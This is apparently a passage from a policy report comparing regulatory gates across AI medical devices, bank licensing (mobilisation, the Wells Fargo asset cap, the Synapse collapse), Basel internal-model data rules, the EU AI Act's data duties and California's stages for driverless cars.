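### Do untested AI devices fail more often?

By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, nearly all through the 510(k) route, which does not require a company to try its software on new patients. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review which found that AI programs with strong evidence before release often do worse in varied clinical settings.

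In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between a lack of reported clinical validation and recalls. In November 2024 they matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those the company had tested on existing patient data, and those it had tested in a prospective trial.

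Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That 43% is a share of recalls, not devices, and about 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. The researchers do not say what share of all 950 devices lacked reported validation. Their averages imply that about 45 of the 60 recalled devices lacked it, as did roughly half of all the devices if the adjustments changed the odds ratio only slightly.

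The study is good evidence of a link, but it can't establish that skipping validation caused the recalls:

- A company may have tested a device without the results appearing in the FDA's summary.
- The researchers did not adjust for how many units were in use. A fault is more likely to come to light in a program that thousands of hospitals run than in one that nobody buys. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but 99% of the recalled units.
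- Some faults had little to do with the AI. Physical and biochemical hazards caused 27 of the recalls, and testing an algorithm on patient data would probably not have caught them. Such tests are more relevant to the 109 recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors.
- A recall shows that somebody found a problem. A careless company might have fewer recalls because it looks for fewer faults, and the study also left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls.

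For the same reason, the 6% recall rate is not evidence that AI devices are safer than the high-risk devices in Mooghali's study, which carry greater dangers and had often been on the market longer. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the numbers in the AI study.

Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. The case for lapsing clearances does not depend on proving that missing validation causes recalls. Like the expiry dates in Utah's pilots, they would require the company to show why its permission should continue.

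### Which steps bind?

The best evidence that the gate constrains companies comes from the start of the process, when they ask the FDA for permission to run clinical studies. In the year to September 2024, companies sought permission for 312 studies, and the FDA turned down 65 at the first attempt. Of those, 51 were approved after one or more revisions, and the other 14 had not been approved by June 2026. The companies had planned these studies and wanted to begin, so the refusals delayed or stopped something they would otherwise have done.

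De Novo review also stops some devices. Of the 72 applications the FDA accepted that year, it granted 29 and refused 18. The other 25 dropped out, some perhaps for business reasons, so the refusals are the stronger evidence. A company without a predicate could not simply use the 510(k) route instead.

Most of the burden of premarket approval falls before the decision, when a company has to pay for a pivotal trial, so the smaller number of refusals understates its effect. The 510(k) route gives some idea of what companies would do without that requirement. The ASR and many AI devices reached the market that way with no reported clinical test. The comparison is imperfect because 510(k) devices are usually less risky, but it suggests that many companies run trials because they have to.

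The 510(k) gate also constrains companies, but it asks them to show something narrower, that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The average application went through 1.7 rounds of review, and companies spent more than two months answering questions. This can delay a sale and improve the evidence for equivalence, but a company can still pass review without finding out how its device performs in a patient.

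Requiring studies after approval changes what companies do, judging by those studies' higher completion rate, but it rarely keeps a device out of use. The device is already on sale, and to remove it the FDA would have to act against a product that doctors are using. A study would work as a gate if approval lapsed when the results were late.

Change control plans are harder to judge. A plan is binding if the company withholds updates that fail the agreed test, but there is normally no public record of failed updates. The FDA could require companies to report how many updates they tested under each plan and how many they withheld from patients.

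## How do financial licences widen in stages?

Bank regulators can limit how large a business becomes, whereas a company can usually sell as many units of a device as it likes once the FDA has cleared it. A new British bank may at first be allowed to hold almost no money. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, stopped Wells Fargo from growing for more than seven years.

### Opening a bank with £50,000

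To take deposits in the UK, a company needs authorisation from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It also needs the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. The company can finish building its bank and then apply for full permission, or first go through *mobilisation*, also called authorisation with restrictions. During mobilisation it is legally a bank, but it may hold no more than £50,000 in total customer deposits.

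Mobilisation helps with a funding problem. Investors may not want to pay for computer systems and staff before they know the bank will get a licence, and without systems and staff the bank can't show it is ready for one. The restricted licence makes it easier to raise money, hire people and sign contracts with suppliers.

A bank still has to do most of the work before it enters. The Bank of England sets different requirements for entering and leaving, including these:

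| Area | To enter mobilisation | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Fully developed | Fully developed |
| Capital | Enough for the restricted stage | Enough for a fully operating bank |
| Leadership | Chair, chief executive and one other executive | All key managers, and usually at least two independent directors |
| Risk controls | Nearly final | Fully developed |
| IT systems | An outline of how the bank will build and test them | Fully developed |

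The regulators list the bank's exit conditions in its authorisation letter. The bank then sends the regulators progress reports, monthly board papers and evidence that it has completed each part of its plan. When it is ready, it applies to have the deposit limit removed.

Mobilisation should last no longer than 12 months, and the bank must apply to leave at least three months before the end, so it has about nine months to finish. By law the regulators may take six months to assess a complete application, so a bank that applies on the last permitted day could exceed the 12-month limit while waiting for their decision.

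If a bank can't finish in time or to the required standard, the regulators may take steps to remove its authorisation, or the bank may choose to give up its licence. The regulators can make allowances for events outside the bank's control. New banks often underestimate how long they will need, especially for IT.

Mobilisation produces little evidence from real customers, unlike Utah's full-review stage, which produces evidence from real patients. A bank with £50,000 in deposits can test whether payments arrive, but it can't learn how its fraud checks would cope with a million accounts. When the bank leaves mobilisation, the stage's limit on deposits ends all at once. The regulators therefore have to rely on plans, documents and tests, followed by ordinary supervision. According to the Bank of England's *Life as an authorised bank (without restrictions)*, a bank's controls must then develop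 in line with its growth.

### Revolut's long mobilisation

Revolut, a financial app company, applied for a UK banking licence in 2021. It received a restricted licence in July 2024 (Revolut, 2024), and the PRA lifted the restrictions in March 2026 (Revolut, 2026). The restricted stage should last no more than 12 months, but Revolut spent almost 20 in it. Coulter (2026), in *Revolut finally wins UK banking licence after five-year tussle*, called the period unusually long.

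The overrun suggests that the time limit is closer to a target than an expiry date. The PRA may have judged that the causes were outside Revolut's control. It may also have been reluctant to cancel the licence of a company that investors valued at $75 billion, and regulators can enforce a deadline more easily against a little-known start-up.

Revolut had more than nine million UK customers when it entered mobilisation and 13 million when it left. The £50,000 limit applied only to its new bank. Existing customers kept their accounts with another Revolut company, which had permission to issue electronic money but was not a bank.

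The gate therefore held back only some of Revolut's plans. It delayed deposit accounts with government-backed protection, and Revolut listed personal loans among the products still to come after the bank opened. But the company could keep adding customers. The delay may have left those customers less protected in the meantime, because their electronic money lacked the deposit protection of a bank account.

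### Conditional approval in the United States

In the United States, the founders of a national bank apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for a charter, or banking licence. They also apply to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for deposit insurance, which repays customers up to a limit if the bank fails. The OCC can give preliminary conditional approval, which lets the founders raise capital, hire staff and build systems, but the bank can't open until the OCC is satisfied that it has met the conditions.

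The American bank takes no deposits at this stage, while a British bank in mobilisation can take up to £50,000, so the practical difference is small. The American system does more to extend the gate after a bank opens. For the first three years, the FDIC generally supervises a bank more closely, requires it to hold more capital than an established bank, and expects it to seek approval before departing substantially from its business plan. The PRA has separate expectations for new and growing banks, including how they would close without a crisis.

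New banks seem to be riskier. FDIC economists found that banks founded between 2000 and 2008 failed at more than twice the rate of small established banks. Many of those banks opened during a property boom, shortly before a financial crisis, so their record may exaggerate the danger in ordinary times. They also failed despite the extra supervision, and nobody can observe how many more would have failed without it. The FDIC extended the period of closer supervision to seven years in 2009 and cut it back to three in 2016. Too few banks opened in between to show which length was better.

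### The cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo had held full permission for generations when the Federal Reserve imposed a new precondition on its growth. In 2016 the public learned that the bank's employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. More scandals followed. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve concluded that the bank had pursued growth without adequately controlling its risks. Its announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), barred further growth until the bank improved.

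The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) prohibited Wells Fargo's average assets over any two consecutive quarters from exceeding its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. If the bank averaged $1.93 trillion in one quarter, it could average $1.97 trillion in the next. Because the rule used averages, the bank could not comply by briefly shrinking on the last day of a quarter. The figures came from a form the bank already had to file.

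The cap did not prohibit any particular business. To have it removed, the bank had to complete four steps:

1. Within 60 days, submit plans for better oversight by its board and better control of compliance and operational risks.
2. Obtain written confirmation from the Federal Reserve that the plans were acceptable.
3. Adopt and implement the plans, then have an outside expert review the improvements. The Federal Reserve had to approve both the expert and the scope of the review.
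4. Obtain written confirmation that it had met all the conditions.

The order also required another outside review, once the changes were part of the bank's normal operations, to assess whether they worked and would last. The order did not make this review a condition for lifting the cap, so the bank could start growing again while the Federal Reserve kept the other requirements in force.

Removing the numerical limit depended on judgement, because plans had to be "acceptable" and the Federal Reserve had to be satisfied with the outside review. These terms are about as vague as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether OpenAI has kept its promise, whereas Wells Fargo's leaders could not lift the limit on their own bank. Any disagreement about the standard also prolonged the restriction. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*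 (Levitt, 2025) reports that the two sides took months to agree on what "adopt and implement" meant.

### Why release took seven years

The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first outside review, and Wells Fargo's executives told investors they expected to finish the work that year. But the Federal Reserve rejected the bank's plans several times. A new chief executive, Charlie Scharf, arrived in late 2019, and his team submitted a plan in 2020. The bank delivered the outside review in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025).

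Part of the delay came from the size of the repair. Levitt describes a manager who investigated a complaint about an out-of-date balance and found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank had no adequate system to ensure that staff processed such deposits quickly. It had thousands of processes to check for similar gaps, and hired thousands of people to strengthen oversight. An internal panel questioned the executive responsible for each repair and scored the work from 1 to 100, and some of the work had to be redone if the score was low.

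An earlier restriction worked much faster. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding down the bank in an emergency. The Federal Reserve barred it from making certain acquisitions and setting up international units, and the bank produced an acceptable plan within months. Rewriting a plan is easier than changing how more than 200,000 employees work, so the length of the later restriction doesn't by itself show that the Federal Reserve was too strict.

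On 3 June 2025, the Federal Reserve announced that the bank had met the conditions for removing the cap (Federal Reserve, 2025). The board's vote was unanimous, according to Banking Dive. The rest of the order ended on 5 March 2026, after the bank completed two outside reviews and showed that its improvements were effective (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrats on the two congressional banking committees, thought the release came too soon. Their letter, from House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), pointed to three actions by other regulators in the previous nine months:

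- The OCC had found failings in the bank's controls against money laundering.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined its advisory business $35 million.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had sued it over fraud on the payment network Zelle, though the bureau had since dropped that case.

The order did not require a spotless record, so these actions don't prove that the Federal Reserve waived any of its conditions. The OCC's finding is the most awkward of the three because it concerned risk management, which the order was meant to fix. Warren and Waters also complained that the Federal Reserve had justified its decision in a "vague two-page order", and asked to see five years of examination reports. The public could check whether Wells Fargo had stayed under the limit, but needed those reports or the outside reviews to judge whether it had earned its release.

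### What the cap cost

The cap constrained Wells Fargo almost at once. *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* reported that the bank shed $15 billion in deposits from financial institutions in the first quarter of 2018 to comply. While the cap was in force, other large US banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8%, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. By the end of 2025, seven months after the Fed lifted the cap, Wells Fargo had assets of $2.15 trillion (American Banker's *Strong consumer results push Wells Fargo profits higher*), about 10% above the old limit.

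The cap did not constrain the bank equally throughout. More than five years in, Scharf said it was "not a material limitation" then because of trends in deposits and loan demand (Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*). He expected it to become one again.

InvestmentNews put the lost profits at about $39 billion by one measure. Such estimates assume that Wells Fargo's assets would otherwise have grown as fast as its competitors'. That probably attributes too much to the cap, since a bank that had just opened millions of fake accounts might have lost customers anyway. But the estimates leave out the cost of repairs. Scharf said the bank had been spending $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year to resolve regulatory issues, according to The Daily Upside's *Unchained Wells Fargo Heads Into 2026 With Fresh Momentum*. Without the cap, the bank would still have needed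 some of those repairs, but it would have had less reason to hurry.

A limit on total assets is also a crude way to control misconduct. Chris Kotowski, an analyst at Oppenheimer, argued in a note quoted by Banking Dive that it encourages a bank to shed its lowest-earning assets, which are often the safest. Todd Baker of Columbia University thought the cap had probably made Wells Fargo a better and more efficient bank, because the bank had moved into businesses that need less capital. Neither effect has much to do with fake accounts. The cap helped mainly by making the repairs urgent for the bank's leaders.

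The Federal Reserve made one public exception. When the pandemic began, the US government offered emergency loans to small businesses through banks, and Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion before reaching its limit. The Federal Reserve agreed not to count loans made under two emergency programmes towards the limit while those programmes lasted (Federal Reserve, 2020). The bank had to pass the benefits it received from the programmes to the US Treasury or to approved non-profit organisations. This let customers get loans without giving the bank a financial incentive to want another emergency.

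### Banking on another company's licence

A company can avoid the entry gate by working with a bank that has already passed it. Customers open accounts in the company's app, and the partner bank holds the money. This can give people useful services without requiring every app developer to become a bank, but somebody has to keep an accurate record of how much of the money belongs to each customer.

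Synapse, a software company without a bank licence, connected about 100 fintech companies with partner banks. The banks held most of the customers' money in pooled accounts. For example, a bank might hold $10 million in one account for 20,000 people and rely on Synapse's ledger to know that one of them owned $600. If the ledger was wrong or unavailable, the bank could not safely pay anyone.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. In May one of its partner banks, Evolve, told the court that it had lost access to Synapse's computer systems and had to freeze customers' accounts. About 85,000 customers of one fintech, Yotta, reported being locked out, according to Banking Dive. The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, to manage the bankruptcy.

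McWilliams (2024), in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Second Status Report*, estimated that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed. The range was wide because nobody had established who owned about $31 million from interest and rebates. Only two former engineers reportedly knew the master login for one of the systems that stored the ledger, and neither had answered her messages. She believed the shortfall probably predated the bankruptcy but never had the money to trace its cause, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*.

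By December 2024 the banks had returned more than $191 million, or 87% of what they had reported holding for customers. The FDIC did not cover the missing money because its insurance pays when a bank fails, and the company that failed, Synapse, was not a bank. Customers still confuse the two kinds of protection, according to *The 'FDIC illusion'* (Ryan, 2026).

In August 2025 the CFPB accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records of customers' funds and to make sure those records matched the banks'. A court then imposed a penalty of only $1, because any penalty lets the bureau use its victims' fund (CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*). In November the bureau allocated $46.2 million to Synapse's customers (CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund*), roughly half to three-quarters of the $60 million to $90 million shortfall it had cited.

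To close the gap in the rules, the FDIC proposed in September 2024 that banks keep records of each owner's balance in such accounts, check them daily against the money held, and have an independent party validate them each year (Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts*). An executive would also have to certify each year that the bank had put the system in place and tested it. Travis Hill, a member of the FDIC's board, voted to advance the proposal but doubted whether the agency had the legal power to adopt it (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Hill became head of the agency in January 2025. As of that March, the FDIC had neither withdrawn the proposal nor indicated what it would do with it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). The agency does not appear to have adopted the proposal since.

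More recently, the FDIC has planned to help small banks assess possible fintech partners. Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, supports the plan but argues that it can't account for risks that arise only when two particular companies work together. For example, a reviewer could have examined Synapse's software and each bank's accounts separately and still missed that the two sets of records disagreed.

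### Depositors and incumbents

The argument for a strict entry gate is that depositors can't inspect a bank themselves. If a new bank fails, its customers may lose access to their money, and other banks usually bear part of the loss through the deposit insurance fund. The higher failure rate among new American banks supports this argument. So does the failure of Synapse, which handled deposits without anyone checking its records and left customers unable to get their money.

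But a strict gate also protects existing banks from competition. A newcomer must pay for staff and systems long before they bring in much income, while its established rivals already have customers. Hardly any new banks opened in the United States after 2010. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused most of the decline in new banks even without any change in regulation. This suggests that the gate was not the only cause, though even a small effect can matter to the companies it keeps out.

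British law makes the safety and soundness of firms the PRA's main objective and facilitating competition a secondary one (Bank of England's *New Bank Start-up Unit*). Mobilisation is a reasonable compromise because it makes starting a bank easier without lowering the standard for full operation. The UK government's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* proposes provisional licences for some other financial firms.

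Entry gates also do little about banks that already have a licence. Wells Fargo would probably have struggled to get a new licence with the controls it had in 2016, yet it was already serving millions of people. Regulators have later gates, such as the approval a bank needs before using its own risk models to calculate how much capital it must hold, but a bank can avoid that one by using the standard method.

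### Limits that a supervisor can enforce

A supervisor can enforce the British deposit limit and the Wells Fargo cap because both are amounts of money. An order telling Wells Fargo to "grow responsibly" would have led to disputes over every new branch. The bank's managers could calculate how far they were below the $1.95 trillion cap, and during the pandemic they met daily to stay under it.

Regular reporting lets the supervisor notice a breach without waiting for a scandal. New British banks must file regulatory returns as soon as they are authorised, even if they hold almost no deposits. Wells Fargo reported its assets every quarter, and its board had to report separately on its work to fix the bank's problems. Synapse's partner banks could report how much they held in total, but that total could not show whether Synapse's ledger recorded a larger amount owed to customers. Comparing the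 two amounts daily, as the FDIC proposed, would probably have exposed a shortfall much earlier.

The supervisor also needs a penalty it is willing to use. The PRA can plausibly remove the licence of a start-up with £50,000 in deposits, because few customers would suffer. The American authorities could hardly have closed Wells Fargo without harming the people they were trying to protect. The Federal Reserve could instead punish the bank's owners every year by withholding permission to grow, while customers kept their accounts. Other banks noticed this penalty. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether her bank was under a secret asset cap, and its shares fell 5% before she clearly denied it.

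## When is there enough data to rely on a model?

Bank supervisors can also decide whether a bank may rely on its own statistics. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses without failing. Riskier loans need more capital. A bank can calculate the amount with a standard formula or with its own model, which often lets it hold less. To use its own model, it must show its supervisor that it has enough good data.

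The rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards each country writes into its own law. The committee calls the use of a bank's own credit models the *internal ratings-based approach*.

### What the bank has to estimate

A bank that uses this approach sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates each grade's *probability of default*, the chance that a borrower in that grade will default within a year. Under the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, a borrower has defaulted if a material payment is more than 90 days late, or if the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely unless the bank takes a step such as selling the collateral.

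*Loss given default* is the share of the debt that the bank then loses. If a company owes €100,000 when it defaults and the bank recovers €60,000, after allowing for costs and delay, the loss given default is 40%. The bank's expected loss for a year is:

probability of default × loss given default × amount owed at default

The committee sets a minimum history for each estimate.

| Estimate | Minimum history |
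|---|---|
| Probability of default | 5 years |
| Loss given default, retail loans | 5 years |
| Loss given default, companies and governments | 7 years, and ideally a full economic cycle |

A new lender may use data from other banks or rating agencies, instead of spending five years collecting its own, if it can show that their borrowers and methods are comparable. In the EU, a bank starting to use the approach can also ask permission to use two years of data instead of five for certain types of loan, according to the European Commission.

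To qualify for the approach, a bank must have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years. The ratings must also play an essential role in its lending and risk management decisions, and the committee does not accept a system built only to qualify. Requiring banks to use their ratings is sensible because a bank that lends on the basis of its ratings will lose money if they are wrong, so it has a reason to make them accurate.

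### Five calm years

Suppose that a bank has 1,000 similar companies in one grade every year for seven years. A recession hits in the first two.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 40 | 50 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The average default rate is 1% over the last five years and 2% over all seven. If the companies owe the bank €100 million and the loss given default is 40%, the bank expects to lose €400,000 a year using the five-year average and €800,000 using the seven-year average. In a year like the second of the seven, it would lose €2 million. It might lose more, because collateral tends to fetch less in a recession.

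The estimate also changes how much capital the bank needs. The committee's formula for company loans converts the bank's estimates into *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The basic minimum is capital worth 8% of that total. For loans with an average of two and a half years left to run, the bank would need about €6.6 million of capital with the 1% estimate and €8.2 million with the 2% estimate. The requirement rises by only about a quarter because the formula already allows for a very bad year.

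The five-year minimum alone would not rule out the lower estimate. But the committee also requires a bank to use any longer relevant history it has, and recommends a representative mix of good and bad years, so this bank could not simply drop the recession. A bank that had opened in year three would have to find evidence about bad years elsewhere or make its estimate more cautious. In the EU, banks must add older years if the last five do not reflect the likely range of default rates. Pretorius (2025) calls this requirement one of the more difficult for European banks.

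A bank must also show that its data represent its current borrowers and that it collected them under comparable lending standards. It must then add a *margin of conservatism*, which makes the estimate more pessimistic to allow for likely errors. The margin must be larger if the data are poor, so a bank with limited data can sometimes pass the gate but will benefit less from doing so.

### Approval and the fallback

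The bank has to convince its supervisor that it meets these requirements at the start and continues to meet them. If it later falls short, it must either show that the effect is immaterial or produce a plan to fix the problem. The supervisor can require more capital in the meantime and, if the bank doesn't carry out the plan, reconsider whether the bank may use the approach.

A bank that can't meet the requirements can still lend. It can use the standard formula, or it may be able to use a *foundation* version of the internal approach, in which it estimates the probability of default itself and uses the regulators' figure for loss given default. In the *advanced* version it estimates both. In *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026), the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed banking rules for the EU, explains why there are two versions. Some banks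 could predict defaults but lacked the data or systems to estimate losses, and regulators expected them to begin with the foundation version and move to the advanced version later.

Regulators no longer let any bank use the advanced version, which relies on the bank's own estimates of loss given default, for loans to other banks, financial firms or large companies. These borrowers rarely default, so even a large bank may have few losses to learn from.

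The fallback makes this gate easier to enforce than a ban on lending, because a supervisor can reject a model without harming the bank's customers much. The fallback also puts smaller banks at a disadvantage. In the UK, the standard formula typically requires more capital for home loans than banks' own models do, according to the Bank of England's *Prudential Regulation Authority unveils options to enhance competition in the mortgage market*. A lender that can't use its own model therefore has higher costs than a rival that can.

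A&O Shearman's *UK PRA publishes discussion paper on proposed reforms to IRB approach* (2025) reports that the regulator acknowledges medium-sized lenders have trouble building models that comply. A contributor to Finextra, a financial technology site, explains that many of these lenders lack enough historical data, and that data covering large changes in default rates are especially hard to find. In July 2025 the regulator raised the possibility of a foundation version of the IRB approach for home loans. Lenders would need less data because they would not have to estimate losses, but they still could not simply guess.

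Since 2017, the committee's standards have also limited how much a bank can gain from its models. Under the *output floor*, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give (Davis Polk (2017)). If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

### What inspectors found in approved models

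The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, conducted 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019 to check models that were already in use. Of these, 161 covered credit models and the rest covered models of market risk and of the risk that a trading partner defaults, according to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*.

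The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 deficiencies that banks have to address. About 30% were of high severity. The ECB estimated that its restrictions, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would raise risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount the models covered. At the basic 8% minimum, banks would need about €22 billion more capital.

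Most banks had enough years of data, but it is much harder to show that the years are the right ones and that the records are accurate. In models for retail and small-business loans, 86% of the histories used to estimate default rates covered at least five years, and 90% included 2009, a year of deep recession. Some of the banks with shorter histories may have had permission to use them. In about 40% of these models, inspectors found that the bank had chosen an inappropriate period or had not properly justified its choice. In 92% of the investigations of these loans, they also found weaknesses in how banks managed and checked their data.

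For retail and small-business loans, 95% of the investigations that examined loss given default led to at least one high-severity finding, compared with 67% for probability of default. The gap is partly because a bank knows within a year whether a borrower has defaulted, but may need much longer to learn how much it will recover. Banks that had set a cut-off for treating recovery as finished put it anywhere from 3 to 15 years after default. A seven-year record may therefore contain many defaults whose final loss is still unknown. About a third of the banks didn't explicitly take these unfinished cases into account.

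The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models overall, but 74% of its 253 decisions contained at least one limitation, such as barring a model for certain loans or requiring more cautious values. A limitation usually lasts until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has fixed the underlying problem. The banks had been using less cautious figures until the ECB intervened, which is good evidence that the gate constrains what they do.

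The findings are weaker evidence that the banks had been careless, because supervisors in different countries had interpreted some rules differently and other rules had been unclear. The ECB also noticed that it was more likely to order a bank to change its method when the rule was precise. When the rule left the bank free to design its own method, the ECB often asked for better documentation or justification. As with Anthropic's late tests, a breach was easier to establish when the rule was precise.

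### Too little history for rare disasters

Banks also need capital for *operational risk*, which covers losses from events such as fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank could calculate this capital with its own model. The bank needed five years of data on its own losses, or three when it first adopted the approach.

The bank had to use five years of data to estimate an annual loss so large that it would expect a larger one only once in a thousand years. The chance that five annual totals include even one loss that large is about 0.5%. Credit risk is easier to model because a bank can observe every year whether each of thousands of borrowers defaults.

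The committee knew that a bank's own record would not be enough, so it also required banks to use other firms' losses and experts' judgements about plausible disasters. But a fraud at another bank is informative only if the two banks have similar controls, and the experts had few real disasters to check their estimates against. Even a bank's own loss data can become outdated when its business or computer systems change, as The Global Treasurer's *Operational Risk* (2005) warned.

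In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the approach. *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cited its complexity and the wide range of methods banks used, which made their results hard to compare and reduced confidence in reported capital. In its announcement, the Basel Committee (2016) added that the approach had left some banks with too little capital. The shortage of data helps explain these problems, because banks had to fill the gaps with assumptions, and two careful banks could choose very different ones.

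The Basel Committee adopted a standard method in its final *Basel III* reforms (2017), which aimed to reduce excessive variation in risk-weighted assets. Banks still have to collect loss data, but they put it into a common formula instead of designing their own.

In March 2026 American regulators proposed going further by requiring banks with at least $700 billion in assets to stop using internal models for credit and operational risk (RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026)). These banks currently have to calculate their capital requirements in two ways, and Orrick (2026) reports that a single standardised approach would replace both. If the regulators adopt this rule, American banks will not be able to use their own credit models to set their capital requirements, however much loan history they have.

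### Scores that nobody has to reach

Outside banking, many organisations assess their own data. In 2017 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence proposed *data readiness levels*, which sort data into three bands. Data in band C may be hard to obtain or not exist in the form people have described. In band B, the organisation has the data and checks whether they are accurate, such as by looking for missing values. Data in band A are suitable for answering a particular question. For example, a hospital's admission records might be good enough to predict how many beds it will need next month but useless for predicting which patients will respond to a drug.

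Lawrence's bands and the Basel rules share the idea that data can be good enough only for a particular use. But Lawrence designed the bands to help teams discuss and plan their work, and nothing in the scheme stops a team from deploying a model while its data are still in band C.

Government data-maturity assessments are even further from being gates. In the UK's version, public bodies rate themselves on a five-level scale, on topics such as data skills and management, and no deployment appears to depend on the score. The rating also describes a whole organisation, so a department that manages its data very well overall may still have a poor dataset for a particular model.

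Departments may score themselves more honestly when a low rating only helps them decide where to invest, because they have little reason to exaggerate. If the government required level four before a department could deploy an AI system, the department would have a reason to give itself a four, and someone else would need to check the rating. Basel supervisors do this checking for banks, and the ECB's 200 investigations suggest that it is expensive.

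### Europe's data rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, in education and to assess people's creditworthiness. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The developer must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination.

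Developers don't have to comply yet. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

The act sets no minimum number of years of data. That is understandable for a law that covers both exam grading and power grids, but it leaves developers to decide what "sufficiently representative" means. For most stand-alone systems, the developer also checks its own compliance before putting the system on the market. Once the duties apply, the act will work as a gate because developers may not lawfully sell a system that fails the requirements. In most cases, though, no official will review the data first. A bank, by contrast, needs its supervisor's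 approval before it can use a capital model.

The two sets of rules also protect different people. The act's high-risk category covers AI used to decide whether a person gets a loan, but not the models banks use to calculate capital. The Basel rules protect depositors and the financial system from a bank that underestimates its losses. A model could predict a bank's total losses accurately while treating some groups of applicants unfairly, so passing one gate does not show that a bank would pass the other.

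### When the future differs from the record

No minimum length of data history can show that the future will resemble the past. The Basel rules address this problem by requiring a bank to demonstrate that the economic conditions behind its data are relevant to current and foreseeable conditions. But a bank can only argue that its data will remain relevant, since it cannot test this in advance.

Even a record that includes a recession can mislead. In 2020 many economies shrank sharply, but government support kept defaults lower than one would expect in such a deep downturn. A bank that treats 2020 as a typical bad year may underestimate defaults in the next one. Adding older data may not help either, because it may reflect lending standards that the bank has since abandoned. And if a bank has lent only to salaried workers for 20 years and then starts lending to the self-employed, its data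 doesn't cover the new customers.

Climate change is a harder case, because the past may contain too few examples of the risk. If floods become more common, a bank's records will probably understate how many homeowners in a river valley will default and how much value their houses will have lost. The committee advises banks to estimate such risks directly where they can, and to add a margin of conservatism if they have little climate data. A bank still has to choose the size of that margin without knowing how wrong its estimate is.

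Banks must review their estimates at least once a year, which lets them correct a model that has started to fail. But defaults usually have to rise before a review can reveal the problem, and by then the bank has already made the loans. The output floor provides some protection in the meantime by limiting how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement, even if the bank and its supervisor both wrongly believe the data are good enough.

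## How do driverless cars move from testing to service?

A bank can check a credit model against old loans whose outcomes are known, but a company developing a driverless car has to collect much of its evidence on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part. California therefore makes these companies advance in steps, with less human supervision at each one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry paying passengers.

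### California's ladder

The DMV updated its rules on 28 April 2026. A company developing a driverless car for ordinary passengers now goes through three stages:

| Stage | In the driver's seat | Public-road test miles required first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a test driver |
| Deployment | Nobody | Another 50,000 without one |

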